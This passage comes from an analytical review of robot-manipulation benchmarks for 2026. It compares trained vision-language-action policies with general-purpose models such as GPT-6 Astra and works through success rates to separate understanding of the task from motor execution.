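The tests so far vary the model's output, whereas *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies how much of the task structure the instruction contains. Its 20 household tasks take place in a grid world, where the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and can't fumble a grasp. For the same task, a coarse instruction might be to clean the shoes, while a detailed one might be to soak the dry rag the agent is holding. The instruction changes as the task progresses, so detailed instructions leave the agent little planning to do.

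To compare instructions across tasks, they used "width", which is roughly the number of facts the agent must track at once to reach the next state that the instruction describes. Getting to the rag has a width of 1, since only the distance matters. Soaking it has a width of 3, because the agent must be at the sink, hold the rag and have the tap running. Cleaning two shoes has a width of 4. Lower success was more consistently associated with greater width than with the number of words, objects or verbs in the instruction.

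Huang and colleagues then trained small VLAs on detailed, medium or coarse instructions and tested each model at the level it was trained on. Success was high with detailed instructions, fell with medium ones and recovered with coarse ones. If coarse instructions require more planning, success would be expected to fall further. They attribute the recovery to coarse instructions being easier to guess from the image, which makes a scene shortcut possible. A separate model trained to predict the instruction from the image had a cross-entropy error of 0.078 for detailed instructions and 0.047 for coarse ones.

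Tests without the instruction partly support this explanation. Success rates fell by 36.3 percentage points for policies trained on detailed instructions and by only 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones, so the second group used language less. But that group succeeded in only 12.8% of trials without an instruction, which means that more than half of its successes had depended on the instruction.

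Policies trained on a mixture of three parts coarse instructions to one part medium and one part detailed did best, succeeding in 55.7% of tests at width 0 and 37.1% at width 3. Policies trained only on coarse instructions succeeded in 26.3% of tests at width 0 and 22.9% at width 3. Those trained only on detailed instructions fell from 34.9% to 1.0%, apparently because they had learned to carry out steps without learning what the steps are for.

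### Plans that include places

A plan can have the right steps in the right order and still be useless if "pick up the napkin" could refer to any of four napkins. *Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced GroundedPlanBench, which tests a model's choice of steps and locations together. The benchmark, a collaboration between Korea University, Microsoft Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has 1,009 episodes based on photographs of 308 real scenes. The model can use four actions (open, grasp, place and close), and it must draw a box around each object the robot should handle and mark a point for each placement.

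A grasp counts only if the model's box and the correct box overlap on at least half of the total area they cover. The placement point must fall inside the correct region. The whole plan succeeds only if every action is right and in an acceptable order. The benchmark allows any order when the order makes no difference, such as when several objects go into one pot.

| Model | Instruction | 1–4 actions | 5–8 actions | 9–26 actions |
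|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Explicit | 67.2% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Implicit | 57.1% | 31.7% | 17.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | Explicit | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT 5.2 with a separate pointing model | Explicit | 41.8% | 13.6% | 8.4% |

GPT 5.2 succeeded on 41.8% of short tasks when it wrote its plan in words and a specialised model found the places, compared with 3.4% on its own. The lower score therefore greatly understates how well it could plan. It still failed more than half of the short tasks with this help, and either the plan or the pointing model could have caused those failures.

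With explicit instructions, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash got about the same share of individual actions right on short tasks (73.1%) as on long ones (75.1%), so its lower success on long tasks seems to come from having more chances to make a mistake. With implicit instructions, such as a request to tidy the table, the share fell from 67.2% on short tasks to 55.9% on long ones, so it also had more trouble working out the steps.

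Jung and colleagues then ran plans on a real arm. For every planner, the same ordinary motion software converted each box and point into a movement. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 10% of trials over ten tasks, and a version trained on plans extracted from robot videos completed 70%. Since the motion software didn't change, the improvement must have come from better plans. This is a neat way to isolate planning on a physical robot, although ten tasks are a small sample.

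### From a goal to seven numbers

*ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University technical report, covers the step from words to motor commands. Its 8,795 multiple-choice questions about real robot recordings describe actions at three levels. A high-level action is a goal, such as closing the microwave. A mid-level action describes a movement in words, such as moving along the positive X direction and rotating clockwise around the Z-axis. A low-level action is a list of seven numbers for the change in position, rotation and gripper opening. Some questions show the scene before and after an action, and the model must choose the action. Others show the first scene and an action, and the model must choose the result.

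The best of 34 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4% overall, while people scored 95.6%. It scored 70.4% on goals, 43.4% on the middle level, movements described in words, and 61.5% on numbers. Random guessing would score about 25%. At the middle level, rotations caused more errors than straight movements or gripper actions did. Bao and colleagues conclude that this level is the main difficulty, because a model must connect a description of a movement to three-dimensional space.

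The drop from goals to movements is well supported, since it appears on average across the 34 models and people had little trouble with the same questions. The recovery at the lowest level is less convincing. Claude Opus 4 chose the correct list of numbers 71.9% and 74.2% of the time on the two datasets with such questions, but it scored only 29.5% and 35.8% when it had to predict what a list would do. The wrong lists were copies of the correct one with signs reversed, a value set to zero or values in the wrong places. A model might therefore find the original by comparing the four options, without understanding the movement. All 34 models predate GPT-6 Astra.

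### Stacking in a given order

Few tests of step order use a trained policy on a real arm. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a single-network policy to do four tasks: choose an action, predict the next camera image, predict how the finished scene should look, and write the instruction that matches a recording. Before acting, the policy normally generates a picture of the finished scene, which helps determine its movements.

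Ralls's *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions* describes four tests on real robots, including one to stack four cubes in any order and another to stack them in a colour order set by the instruction. With a set order, Dynin-Robotics succeeded in 68.5% of trials, π0.5 in 64.0% and Cosmos Policy, a world-action model from NVIDIA, in 42.0%. Yet Cosmos Policy was the best of the group when the order was free. It could clearly stack cubes, so its low score with a set order probably comes from not following the order.

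Dynin-Robotics's lead over π0.5 is much weaker evidence. Distinguishing 64.0% from 68.5% would take about 1,700 trials of each policy, by the same calculation that gave 356 for distinguishing 60% from 70%. Distinguishing Dynin-Robotics from Cosmos Policy would take about 50.

Adding the predicted picture does not always help. Ralls reports that in simulated tests with reworded instructions, the policy got worse when the researchers added either the picture of the finished scene or the prediction of the next image alone, but improved when they added both.

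Stacking is a special case because the finished tower shows the order of the steps, from bottom to top. A picture of the result therefore contains all the information the robot needs, and temporal logic can express the goal as a set of conditions on the final state, without "then". But if the instruction is to wipe the table and then set out the plates, the finished scene can look the same in either order, and a robot that set out the plates first and wiped around them would match the picture.

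### From a written plan to a moving arm

A model that can write a correct plan may not use the same knowledge to control a robot arm. In the system that Jung and colleagues tested, the arm is guaranteed to follow the plan because the motion software carries out whatever the plan specifies. With an end-to-end policy, there is no guarantee that what the model knows will guide what the arm does. The name of the requested object was easy to decode from π0.5 while the arm reached for something else, and the policies in LIBERO-PRO that could perform two tasks separately could not perform them in sequence.

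There is some evidence that learning about goals can help a policy act on them. Lee and colleagues found that, on two simulated tasks, Dynin-Robotics succeeded more often with changed instructions when it learned all four of its training tasks than when it learned only to choose actions. But they compared success rates, so the extra training could also have improved the movements.

A better test keeps the movement the same and varies only the knowledge required. *Spa-Bench* (2026) does this for spatial relations on a real robot. It includes tasks in which the policy must work out a position from the scene, and controls that require the same motion without that inference. For example, if a robot can put a block on a marked spot but fails when the same spot is described as "between the two cups", the failure is not due to its movement. Similar pairs could test order. The robot would first receive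 two steps as separate instructions in the right sequence, then a single instruction from which it must work out the sequence itself.

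## General-purpose models and trained robot policies compared

Most of the tests so far compare one system's performance before and after a change to the instruction. Researchers can also separate semantic from motor reliability by running different kinds of system on the same tasks. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra often work out what a task requires but execute it poorly, while trained policies often move well but fail when the task depends on language, memory or general knowledge. Much of the evidence comes from RoboDojo, where researchers have tested both.

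### RoboDojo in July 2026

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides its 42 simulated tasks into five groups, called dimensions. The table gives success rates from the first leaderboard, which covered 30 trained policies.

| Dimension | Tasks | Typical demand | Best policy | π0.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Cope with new objects, lighting and up to 25 items of clutter | 9.33% | 8.17% | 87.83% |
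| Precision | 8 | Insert tubes into narrow holes | 12.00% | 5.50% | 64.00% |
| Long-Horizon | 8 | Sort several objects into their places | 14.92% | 14.67% | 74.25% |
| Memory | 6 | Pick an object that matches one no longer in view | 12.11% | 4.56% | 74.33% |
| Open | 8 | Apply a familiar skill to a new goal | 1.67% | 1.67% | 79.75% |
| Average of the five | 42 | | 8.80% | 6.91% | 76.03% |

Each task has 50 trials, and most policies ran them three times, with a separately trained copy each time. Each trial is marked pass or fail and given a score out of 100 that allows partial credit. The human experts steered the simulated robot by hand under the same time limits, so the tasks are feasible. The tasks are much harder than those in LIBERO, where OpenVLA-OFT nearly always succeeds. Its success rate here was 0.02%.

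The Open tasks come closest to testing semantic reliability. They require skills that appear in the training data, such as grasping, but the data has no demonstrations of the tasks themselves. People found them slightly easier than the Long-Horizon tasks, but π0.5 succeeded on them only about a ninth as often as on the Long-Horizon tasks. This suggests that new goals caused a large part of π0.5's difficulty, although the Open tasks also involve unfamiliar objects and positions.

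RoboDojo also has 18 tasks for real robots, six on each of three two-armed robot models. Three evaluators score every trial under a double-blind protocol. π0.5 was the best of ten policies, with 12.8% success in 180 trials, while human operators completed every trial. Chen and colleagues did not match the real tasks to simulated ones, so the success rates in simulation and on real robots don't show how well skills transfer from simulation.

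### GPT-6 Astra's uneven profile

After its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score on the simulated leaderboard. The newsletter Understanding Robots found that the model did very well on tasks that need "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The strongest specialised policies were more precise but couldn't cope with variations in meaning.

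*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, a September report by the Galbot Team, shows the same contrast on ten RoboDojo tasks. The table gives scores with partial credit. Galaxea and π0.5 are trained policies, and their scores come from the public leaderboard, reweighted to match these ten tasks. The last column gives scores for the hybrid, in which GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's proposed movements.

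| Task | Galaxea | π0.5 | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify objects | 10.3 | 24.7 | 100 | 71 |
| Classify by language | 1.1 | 0.6 | 60 | 38 |
| Arrange the largest number | 4.1 | 2.3 | 57 | 50 |
| Pack objects into a box | 17.1 | 18.4 | 50 | 50 |
| Fold clothes | 32.8 | 29.1 | 40 | 100 |
| Imitate a sorting sequence | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0 | 53 |
| Organize the table | 46.3 | 23.3 | 30 | 60 |
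| Put bottles in a bin | 96.3 | 79.9 | 36 | 100 |
| Build a tower | 82.9 | 37.7 | 12 | 64 |
| Make a Kong in mahjong | 90.0 | 26.7 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 38.3 | 24.4 | 37.8 | 62.6 |

Galaxea and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same average score but almost opposite strengths, like the invented robots A and B. GPT-6 Astra sorted every object correctly in a task where Galaxea scored 10.3, but it scored 12 on building a tower, which Galaxea usually managed. GPT-6 Astra had only five trials per task, so its score on each task is a rough estimate.

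A model can have the knowledge a task needs and still score low. In the sorting-sequence task, the robot watches another arm put objects into a basket and must repeat the order. GPT-6 Astra scored 0 alone and π0.5 scored 1.6, but together they scored 53. The memory of the order probably came from GPT-6 Astra, since π0.5 supplied most of the movements and had rarely succeeded alone. If so, GPT-6 Astra failed alone because it couldn't carry out the sequence it had seen.

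### How the mix of tasks decides the ranking

When two systems have opposite strengths, the choice of tasks determines which one comes first. Without the mahjong task, GPT-6 Astra would lead Galaxea by about 43 to 33 on a simple average of the other nine tasks. If the object-classification task were removed instead, Galaxea would lead by about 41 to 32. Understanding Robots similarly notes that a couple more tasks of the kind GPT-6 Astra is bad at might have put another model first on the full benchmark.

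The method of averaging also affects the ranking. RoboDojo weights its five dimensions equally so that those with more tasks don't dominate, which makes each of the six Memory tasks count twice as much as each of the 12 Generalization tasks. In July, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's high Memory score put it first with 8.80%, ahead of Spatial Forcing with 8.04%. Without Memory, Spatial Forcing would have led by 9.0% to 8.0%. Neither ranking is more correct, since the benchmark doesn't determine how much memory should matter to a buyer.

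RoboDojo's maintainers have since separated VLAs and world models from agent-based systems such as GPT-6 Astra on the simulated leaderboard. This is reasonable because a shared list can make a difference in preparation or speed look like a difference in skill. A trained policy learns from the benchmark's demonstrations and produces movements quickly, while a general-purpose model may have seen no demonstrations and may take many seconds over each decision. But separate lists also make it harder to compare the two groups' scores for each dimension, which would show that they fail at different things.

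NVIDIA ranks general-purpose models and trained robot policies on one RoboLab leaderboard and labels each entry by type. Two agent-based systems lead with 86.0% and 57.1%, followed by the best trained policy at 51.0%. RoboLab provides no training data for its tasks, so trained policies lack one of their usual advantages.

Both leaderboards may be missing the best trained policies. According to Understanding Robots, companies such as Generalist, Dyna and Skild have published impressive videos but almost no independent evaluations. The comparison is therefore mostly between leading general-purpose models and the trained policies that developers have released.

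### Simple instructions and difficult movements

A test can show that GPT-6 Astra's weakness is physical only if its tasks are easy to understand. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, LIBERO-GeoMotion, as part of a study with more than 2,000 trials. The test uses LIBERO's objects and simple goals, but the robot has to align objects precisely, or move and rotate them at the same time. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials on this test.

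The same study measured 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 26.92% on RoboDojo. The RoboTwin result is within the range of results for the four trained policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, though the two studies used different set-ups. On real robots, GPT-6 Astra handled simple pick-and-place tasks reliably but succeeded in only 40% of trials overall and failed some of the more constrained tasks every time.

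The result on LIBERO-GeoMotion makes misunderstood instructions an unlikely explanation for most failures, but motor control isn't the whole problem either. Some tasks require the model to predict the consequences of a movement, such as whether a grasp will leave room to turn the object later. A model that predicts these wrongly may identify the goal correctly and move the hand accurately to the wrong place. This still counts as a motor failure, but a more precise arm wouldn't fix it.

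*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 household tasks into levels by the physical contact they require. At the first level, the robot only has to choose a good grip and align the object, as when hanging a hat on a rack. At the second, it also has to control force, as when wiping a whiteboard. At the third, it also has to let go and regrip partway through, as when unscrewing a bottle cap. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times on a real robot and three times in a matching simulation.

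| Level | Tasks | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip and alignment | 5 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Control of force | 7 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Force with changes of grip | 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The levels depend on the starting arrangement as well as the goal. Sweeping blocks into a dustpan is a second-level task if they lie together at its mouth, but a third-level task if they are scattered, because the brush has to make contact several times. The request is equally easy to understand in both cases. GPT-6 Astra also often made some progress, such as turning a cap without getting it off, which suggests that it had interpreted the task correctly.

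Even if the trials were independent, zero successes in 12 trials at the third level would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The evidence that the simulation predicts real results is also weaker than it looks. Yu and colleagues report the same number of successes in simulation and in real trials for ten of the 16 tasks, but four of those are the third-level tasks, where every trial failed. Of the other 12 tasks, six matched and six differed by one success out of three. The overall decline in both settings is more convincing than the agreement on individual tasks.

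### More steps and more demonstrations

In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported 81.9% success on RoboDojo, three times the rate Zhou and colleagues found for the same model. The Joint Research Team let GPT-6 Astra prepare from the training demonstrations and take up to ten times the normal number of steps.

The material GPT-6 Astra prepared could include recorded trajectories, grasp positions and programs that adapt them to a new scene. Some of its motor skill therefore came from the demonstrations, as a trained policy's does, although its weights did not change. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, this preparation raised success within the normal step limit from 70.8% to 90.8%.

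The extra steps made a larger difference on RoboDojo. The Joint Research Team let each trial continue past the normal limit without resetting the scene, and the success rate roughly tripled. The rate within the normal limit must therefore have been about 27%, close to the 26.92% of Zhou and colleagues. Success rose most on the Precision tasks, where a model that misses a hole by a few millimetres can detect the error and try again.

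These results say something about both reliabilities. If a robot can finish a task only by pursuing the right goal, then GPT-6 Astra had the right goal in at least 81.9% of trials by the end. Suppose it also had the right goal from the start in those trials. Then its motor reliability within the normal limit was at most

0.27 / 0.819 ≈ 0.33

So about two thirds or more of its attempts at the right task were unfinished at the normal step limit. The assumption may not hold in every trial, because a model can also use the extra steps to detect that it has misread the task.

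Simple repetition would have produced an even higher success rate. If each block of steps gave an independent 27% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within ten blocks would be

1 − (1 − 0.27)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

The observed rate was 82%, so some trials must have been harder to rescue than others. A dropped object may land out of reach, or the model may keep making the same mistake.

A claim that GPT-6 Astra "can do" 82% of RoboDojo is therefore incomplete without the step budget. Comparing its 81.9% with the 8.80% of the best policy in July is also unfair to the policy, which had only the normal number of steps. These results don't show how much π0.5 would gain from ten times as many steps. It might gain little, because a policy trained on successful demonstrations has seen few examples of recovering from mistakes, but this needs testing.

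The larger budget is reasonable for a robot that can make many attempts, such as one sorting samples overnight, but not for one carrying soup. The Joint Research Team found that on real robots GPT-6 Astra could no longer easily succeed by taking extra steps, because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time. Simulators usually hide the need to act in real time by pausing while the model thinks. In one of the Galbot Team's locomotion tests, 30 seconds of simulated movement required 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra, which averaged almost 40 seconds each and took nearly three hours. The Joint Research Team has built a prototype benchmark that doesn't pause while the model thinks, and the model's view of the scene was sometimes out of date by the time it acted.

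### A general-purpose model supervising a policy

Combining a system that understands the task with one that moves well should help. The Joint Research Team compared several ways of using GPT-6 Astra to supervise π0.5 on RoboDojo.

| Arrangement | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% |
| GPT-6 Astra only gives π0.5 instructions | 5.83% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's proposed actions | Up to 25.83% |
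| The same review, with demonstrations for GPT-6 Astra | 54.17% |

Better instructions did not help, likely in part because π0.5 often fails to act on unfamiliar instructions, as target replacement showed. The one-point drop is too small to mean much. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the proposed actions, it could replace a wrong movement before the arm made it, so the result no longer depended on how π0.5 responded to instructions. Adding demonstrations then more than doubled the success rate, but this arrangement also cost the most.

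The Galbot Team's trials give a fairer comparison between GPT-6 Astra alone and the hybrid because both started from the same scenes. The hybrid succeeded in 24 of 50 RoboDojo trials (48%) and GPT-6 Astra alone in 13 (26%). π0.5's published results imply a success rate of about 16% on the same mix of tasks. The hybrid used 625 million tokens and GPT-6 Astra alone used 1.13 billion, which would cost about $12 and $23 per trial by the Joint Research Team's rough estimate of a dollar per million tokens.

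The hybrid improved most on tasks where movement was the difficulty, such as folding clothes and putting bottles in a bin. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone on both classification tasks. π0.5's proposals may have led it towards the wrong objects or places in those tasks, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

The order was reversed on ten RoboLab tasks, where GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, the hybrid in 46 and π0.5 in 18. The Galbot Team points out that these tasks mostly involve picking things up and putting them down with one arm, which GPT-6 Astra can already plan on its own, and that π0.5 had no training on them. Adding a policy helps when it has a skill that the general-purpose model lacks. With simulated multi-fingered hands, for example, GPT-6 Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100, π0.5 scored 44.2 and the hybrid scored 61.6.

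A poor supervisor can also make a good policy worse. *Claude plays robotics*, a July 2026 study published by Anthropic, tested earlier language models as supervisors of a VLA on simulated kitchen tasks (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). The combination did worse than the VLA alone, although the drop was small with the best supervisors. The older models more often deferred to the VLA indiscriminately and were worse at recognising when a proposed action would fail. On tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone, the strongest models improved the results. This fits the RoboDojo trials, where π0.5 usually failed, so a supervisor could hardly make the results worse.

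### How much depends on the controls

Berman and colleagues also changed the controls while keeping the model the same. The controls ranged from setting the force of each motor to giving high-level commands to a pretrained policy. They concluded that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the controls as on the model itself.

The models could control the gripper directly in the kitchen tasks, which were adapted from LIBERO. At each turn they received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then chose the next small movement. They succeeded in between 0% and 5.5% of trials, although newer models got further before failing. The same models did far better when a VLA produced the movements. A request to put the plate on the stove is equally easy to understand with either interface, so the low scores for direct control can't be a measure of how well the models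 understood the request.

Even small changes to the controls can affect how well a model performs. The Joint Research Team found that GPT-6 Astra did worse when it set joint angles than when it chose positions for the hand. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the evaluator Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With new controls that let the model adjust the speed and send several commands at once, successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, though ten attempts are too few to measure the change precisely. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

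A benchmark score for a general-purpose model therefore measures the model and its harness together. In Zhou and colleagues' harness, for example, the model can query the simulator to check whether the task is finished, which prevents it from stopping too early. A home robot has no simulator to query, so it would have to ask its owner.

### Humanoids at the end of 2026

In November 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) released a preview of AA-Robotics-Sim, which tests language models on a simulated humanoid robot. The models write code to direct the robot, and a separate controller keeps it balanced. Each model gets five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and can keep only its own notes and code. It then attempts ten new scenes per task.

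GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the nine models, with 71.0 out of 100 including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 trials. Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 57.5, and the original GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, scored 46.1. The leaders improved unevenly across tasks. According to Laurente-Ticong, all nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Each time a robot lifted a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

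In the walking task, the controller kept the robot balanced, so the model only had to choose where to go. Grasping left more of the movement to the model. The difference between the two tasks therefore depends on how much of the movement the model had to control, as well as on what the models know. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The number of broken dishes doesn't show whether the models ignored the warning or lacked the control to act on it.

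Robots' Last Exam, another benchmark from November 2026, comes closer to testing models without the limits of a robot's body. It has 16 complete workflows based on real jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. According to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, nine models first controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the models completed a workflow when they had to use a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary limits on its reach.

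At least five of Claude Fable 5.2's 16 failures with the full robot can't be due to a general inability to understand the workflow. The other 11 are harder to explain, because a floating gripper can still miss or drop a cup. The model also completed 46 of 80 shorter tasks that started from a prepared scene, so keeping track of a long job may have been part of the difficulty. A test of whether its decisions were right would have to remove grasping as well, as the privileged action in the *Auriga Technical Report* does.

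## Measuring decisions without the arm

An experimenter can find out which part of a robot system causes its failures by replacing one part with something that almost never fails. The remaining failures must then come from the rest of the system. In the product formula, a perfect arm makes the chance of successful execution 1, so the success rate estimates P(right goal). If the source of goals is perfect instead, P(right goal) is 1 and the success rate measures execution alone.

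In practice the replacement is never quite perfect, and it can change how the other part behaves. For example, a model whose arm never drops anything doesn't have to work out how to recover from a drop.

### SayCan's two success rates

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, did not replace any part of their robot, but they scored its plans separately from its execution. For each skill on SayCan's menu, such as "find a sponge", a language model estimates how likely it is to be a useful next step for the instruction. A second network estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current state. SayCan picks the skill with the highest product:

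P(skill is a right next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

This resembles the product formula, but here the robot uses it to choose what to do. If someone asks for an apple and none is in view, "pick up the apple" scores well on the first factor but badly on the second, so the robot may look for one instead.

On 101 instructions, SayCan chose a workable series of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Assuming it completed tasks only when its plan was workable, it carried out about 88% of its workable plans.

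Each rate reflects more than one ability. The planning rate benefits from the second network, which steers the language model away from skills that the robot can't perform at that moment. The execution rate depends partly on understanding, because each skill receives its own description as text. If a robot chooses "pick up the red can" and then picks up the green one, it has misread an instruction, but the trial counts as a good plan with failed execution.

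*Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (2023) used a similar pair of rates in a user study. People asked for a drawer or a tool in words, with or without pointing. The robot passed on planning if it found the right object within three attempts, and on execution if it completed the task within three attempts. Because there were only a few drawers, the robot could sometimes pass the planning test by elimination.

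### Moving the object without the arm

In one experiment in the *Auriga Technical Report*, StellarEdge's developers removed the arm and gave GPT-6 Astra a privileged action that moves an object along a series of waypoints. The model still has to find the object in the camera images, decide where it should go, and specify each position and angle on the way. The object stops if it hits something and settles under gravity at the end of the move, so a bowl placed off-centre can still tip over. The action then reports where the object came to rest.

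They ran five trials of each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks and compared the results with those of two systems that use the arm: RoboProbe, the minimal harness of Zhang and colleagues, and Auriga itself. The last column below shows how much Auriga recovers of the difference between RoboProbe and the arm-free version.

| Dimension | Without the arm | RoboProbe | Auriga | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
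| Generalization | 81.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 23% |
| Precision | 65.0% | 2.5% | 50.0% | 76% |
| Long-Horizon | 70.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 60% |
| Memory | 96.7% | 40.8% | 90.0% | 88% |
| Open | 67.5% | 30.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average of the five | 76.2% | 22.5% | 59.2% | 68% |

For the averages, the calculation is

(59.2 − 22.5) / (76.2 − 22.5) = 36.7 / 53.7 ≈ 68.3%

The Memory result helps explain why GPT-6 Astra alone scored zero at repeating a sorting sequence in the Galbot Team's trials. Without the arm, it failed only one of 30 Memory trials, so it must have repeated the sequence correctly in at least four of five attempts. This suggests that it could remember the order but could not carry it out with the arm.

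Auriga recovers least on the Generalization tasks, which include folding clothes, hanging mugs and sweeping up blocks. On the Open tasks, Auriga with the arm and GPT-6 Astra without it each succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, though not necessarily the same 27.

### How much of the gap is due to the arm

The arm may not account for all of this 53.7-point planning–execution gap, because the two set-ups differ in other ways. In the arm-free trials, GPT-6 Astra ran at high reasoning effort and used Auriga's harness, which includes tools for measuring positions in three dimensions. With RoboProbe, GPT-6 Astra had no such tools and ran at medium effort. A cleaner comparison is between Auriga with and without the privileged action, which differ by 17.0 points with the same harness and reasoning effort.

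The other 36.7 points, the improvement from RoboProbe to Auriga, come partly from better control of the arm and probably partly from better information. When the developers removed the measurement tools from Auriga on ten tasks, successes fell from 46 to 30 out of 50. During development, the score rose from 30.0 to 45.5 out of 100 when they reorganised the harness around the exact wording of each task's specification, although the two scores may not cover the same trials. Auriga also shows the model the benchmark's official task page with its scoring rules, which a household robot wouldn't have.

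StellarEdge was evaluating its own product, and the 68.3% depends on the baseline it chose. PyRUA-Lean, another harness for GPT-6 Astra at high effort, succeeded in 50.4% of trials on the full benchmark, compared with 57.7% for Auriga. With PyRUA-Lean as the baseline, Auriga would close only about 29% of the gap to the arm-free rate. The developers also improved Auriga over 13 rounds by studying its failures on RoboDojo tasks, then evaluated the final version on the same benchmark.

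The overall rates for the two systems with arms change little in a much larger sample. Auriga scores 57.7% over 6,300 trials, close to its 59.2% in the small test, and RoboProbe again scores 22.5%. Rates for single dimensions are less stable, with Auriga falling from 50.0% to 38.5% on Precision. The arm-free rate comes only from the small test, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 159 of 210 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 69% to 81%.

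### What the remaining failures contain

GPT-6 Astra presumably had the right goal in the arm-free trials that succeeded. The 23.8% that failed can't all be counted as misunderstandings, because a model with the right goal can still misjudge a position by a few millimetres, choose a path that hits another object, build an unstable stack or run out of steps. The privileged action may also leave some physical difficulty in tasks such as folding clothes or pouring, where moving one solid object isn't enough.

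Four dimensions accounted for all but one of the 51 failures, fairly evenly, with 14 in Precision, 13 in Open, 12 in Long-Horizon and 11 in Generalization. The other was in Memory. Many of the Precision failures were probably positioning errors. Precision tasks have simple goals, such as putting a key in a lock, and GO-3 Nano Preview, which combines an agent with a world-action model, succeeded in 76.0% of Precision trials on the full benchmark using the arm, compared with 65.0% for GPT-6 Astra without it. The report calls the arm-free rate an "upper bound", but a system that judges more exactly where an object should go could exceed it.

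Misreadings are more likely in the Open tasks, which have new goals, but the success rate doesn't show what caused the failures. The Joint Research Team's 81.9% success with extra steps and preparation also suggests that GPT-6 Astra can understand some of the tasks it failed here.

Replacing more of the system could separate these causes. If the simulator also gave the model the true position of every object, errors in locating them would disappear. If the model could also issue the command "put the key in the lock", errors in choosing the path and final angle would disappear too. Most of the remaining failures would then be errors about the goal or the order of steps.

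### Inferring the goal from the approach

*From Intention to Execution* still uses the arm and infers the robot's goal from where its hand goes. Its test suite, INT-ACT, expands four tasks from the simulator SimplerEnv into 50. The new tasks introduce unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and distracting objects. Most of the policies tested had trained on BridgeV2, a large set of robot demonstrations. Each policy attempted every task 72 times.

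INT-ACT counts an intention as correct if the gripper comes within 5 centimetres of the target object at any moment in the trial. It separately scores whether the robot grasps that object and whether it completes the task. The table gives averages over all categories. Both versions of π0 start from a pretrained vision-language model, but only one also includes π0's earlier robot training.

| Policy | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Task success |
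|---|---|---|---|
| π0, with earlier robot training | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

All of these except Octo build on a vision-language model. The paper reports correct-intention rates of 80% to 100% for most such policies and concludes that they can identify what to do but often can't do it. Dividing their success rates by their intention rates supports this, since only about 25% to 55% of correct approaches ended in success.

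Some results fall far below the range of 80% to 100%. SpatialVLA approached the right object in only 17.7% of trials when both the object and its destination were unfamiliar. When the instruction required common sense and the scene contained distracting objects, the four policies built on vision-language models scored between 38.9% and 55.6%.

The intention score also ignores the destination. In one task, the robot has to put an eggplant on a keyboard. The version of π0 with earlier robot training approached the eggplant in every trial and grasped it in 90%, but succeeded in only 28%. The score can't show whether it headed for the keyboard and missed, or took the eggplant somewhere else. Part of the "Intention-Action Gap" could therefore come from the robot pursuing the wrong goal.

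Choosing and moving are also not fully separate in these policies. Changing only the destination altered the grasping rate by up to 40% in some cases, although the object and the required grasp stayed the same. If a system chose a goal and passed it to an independent grasping program, the destination wouldn't affect the grasping rate.

### Why target replacement finds the opposite weakness

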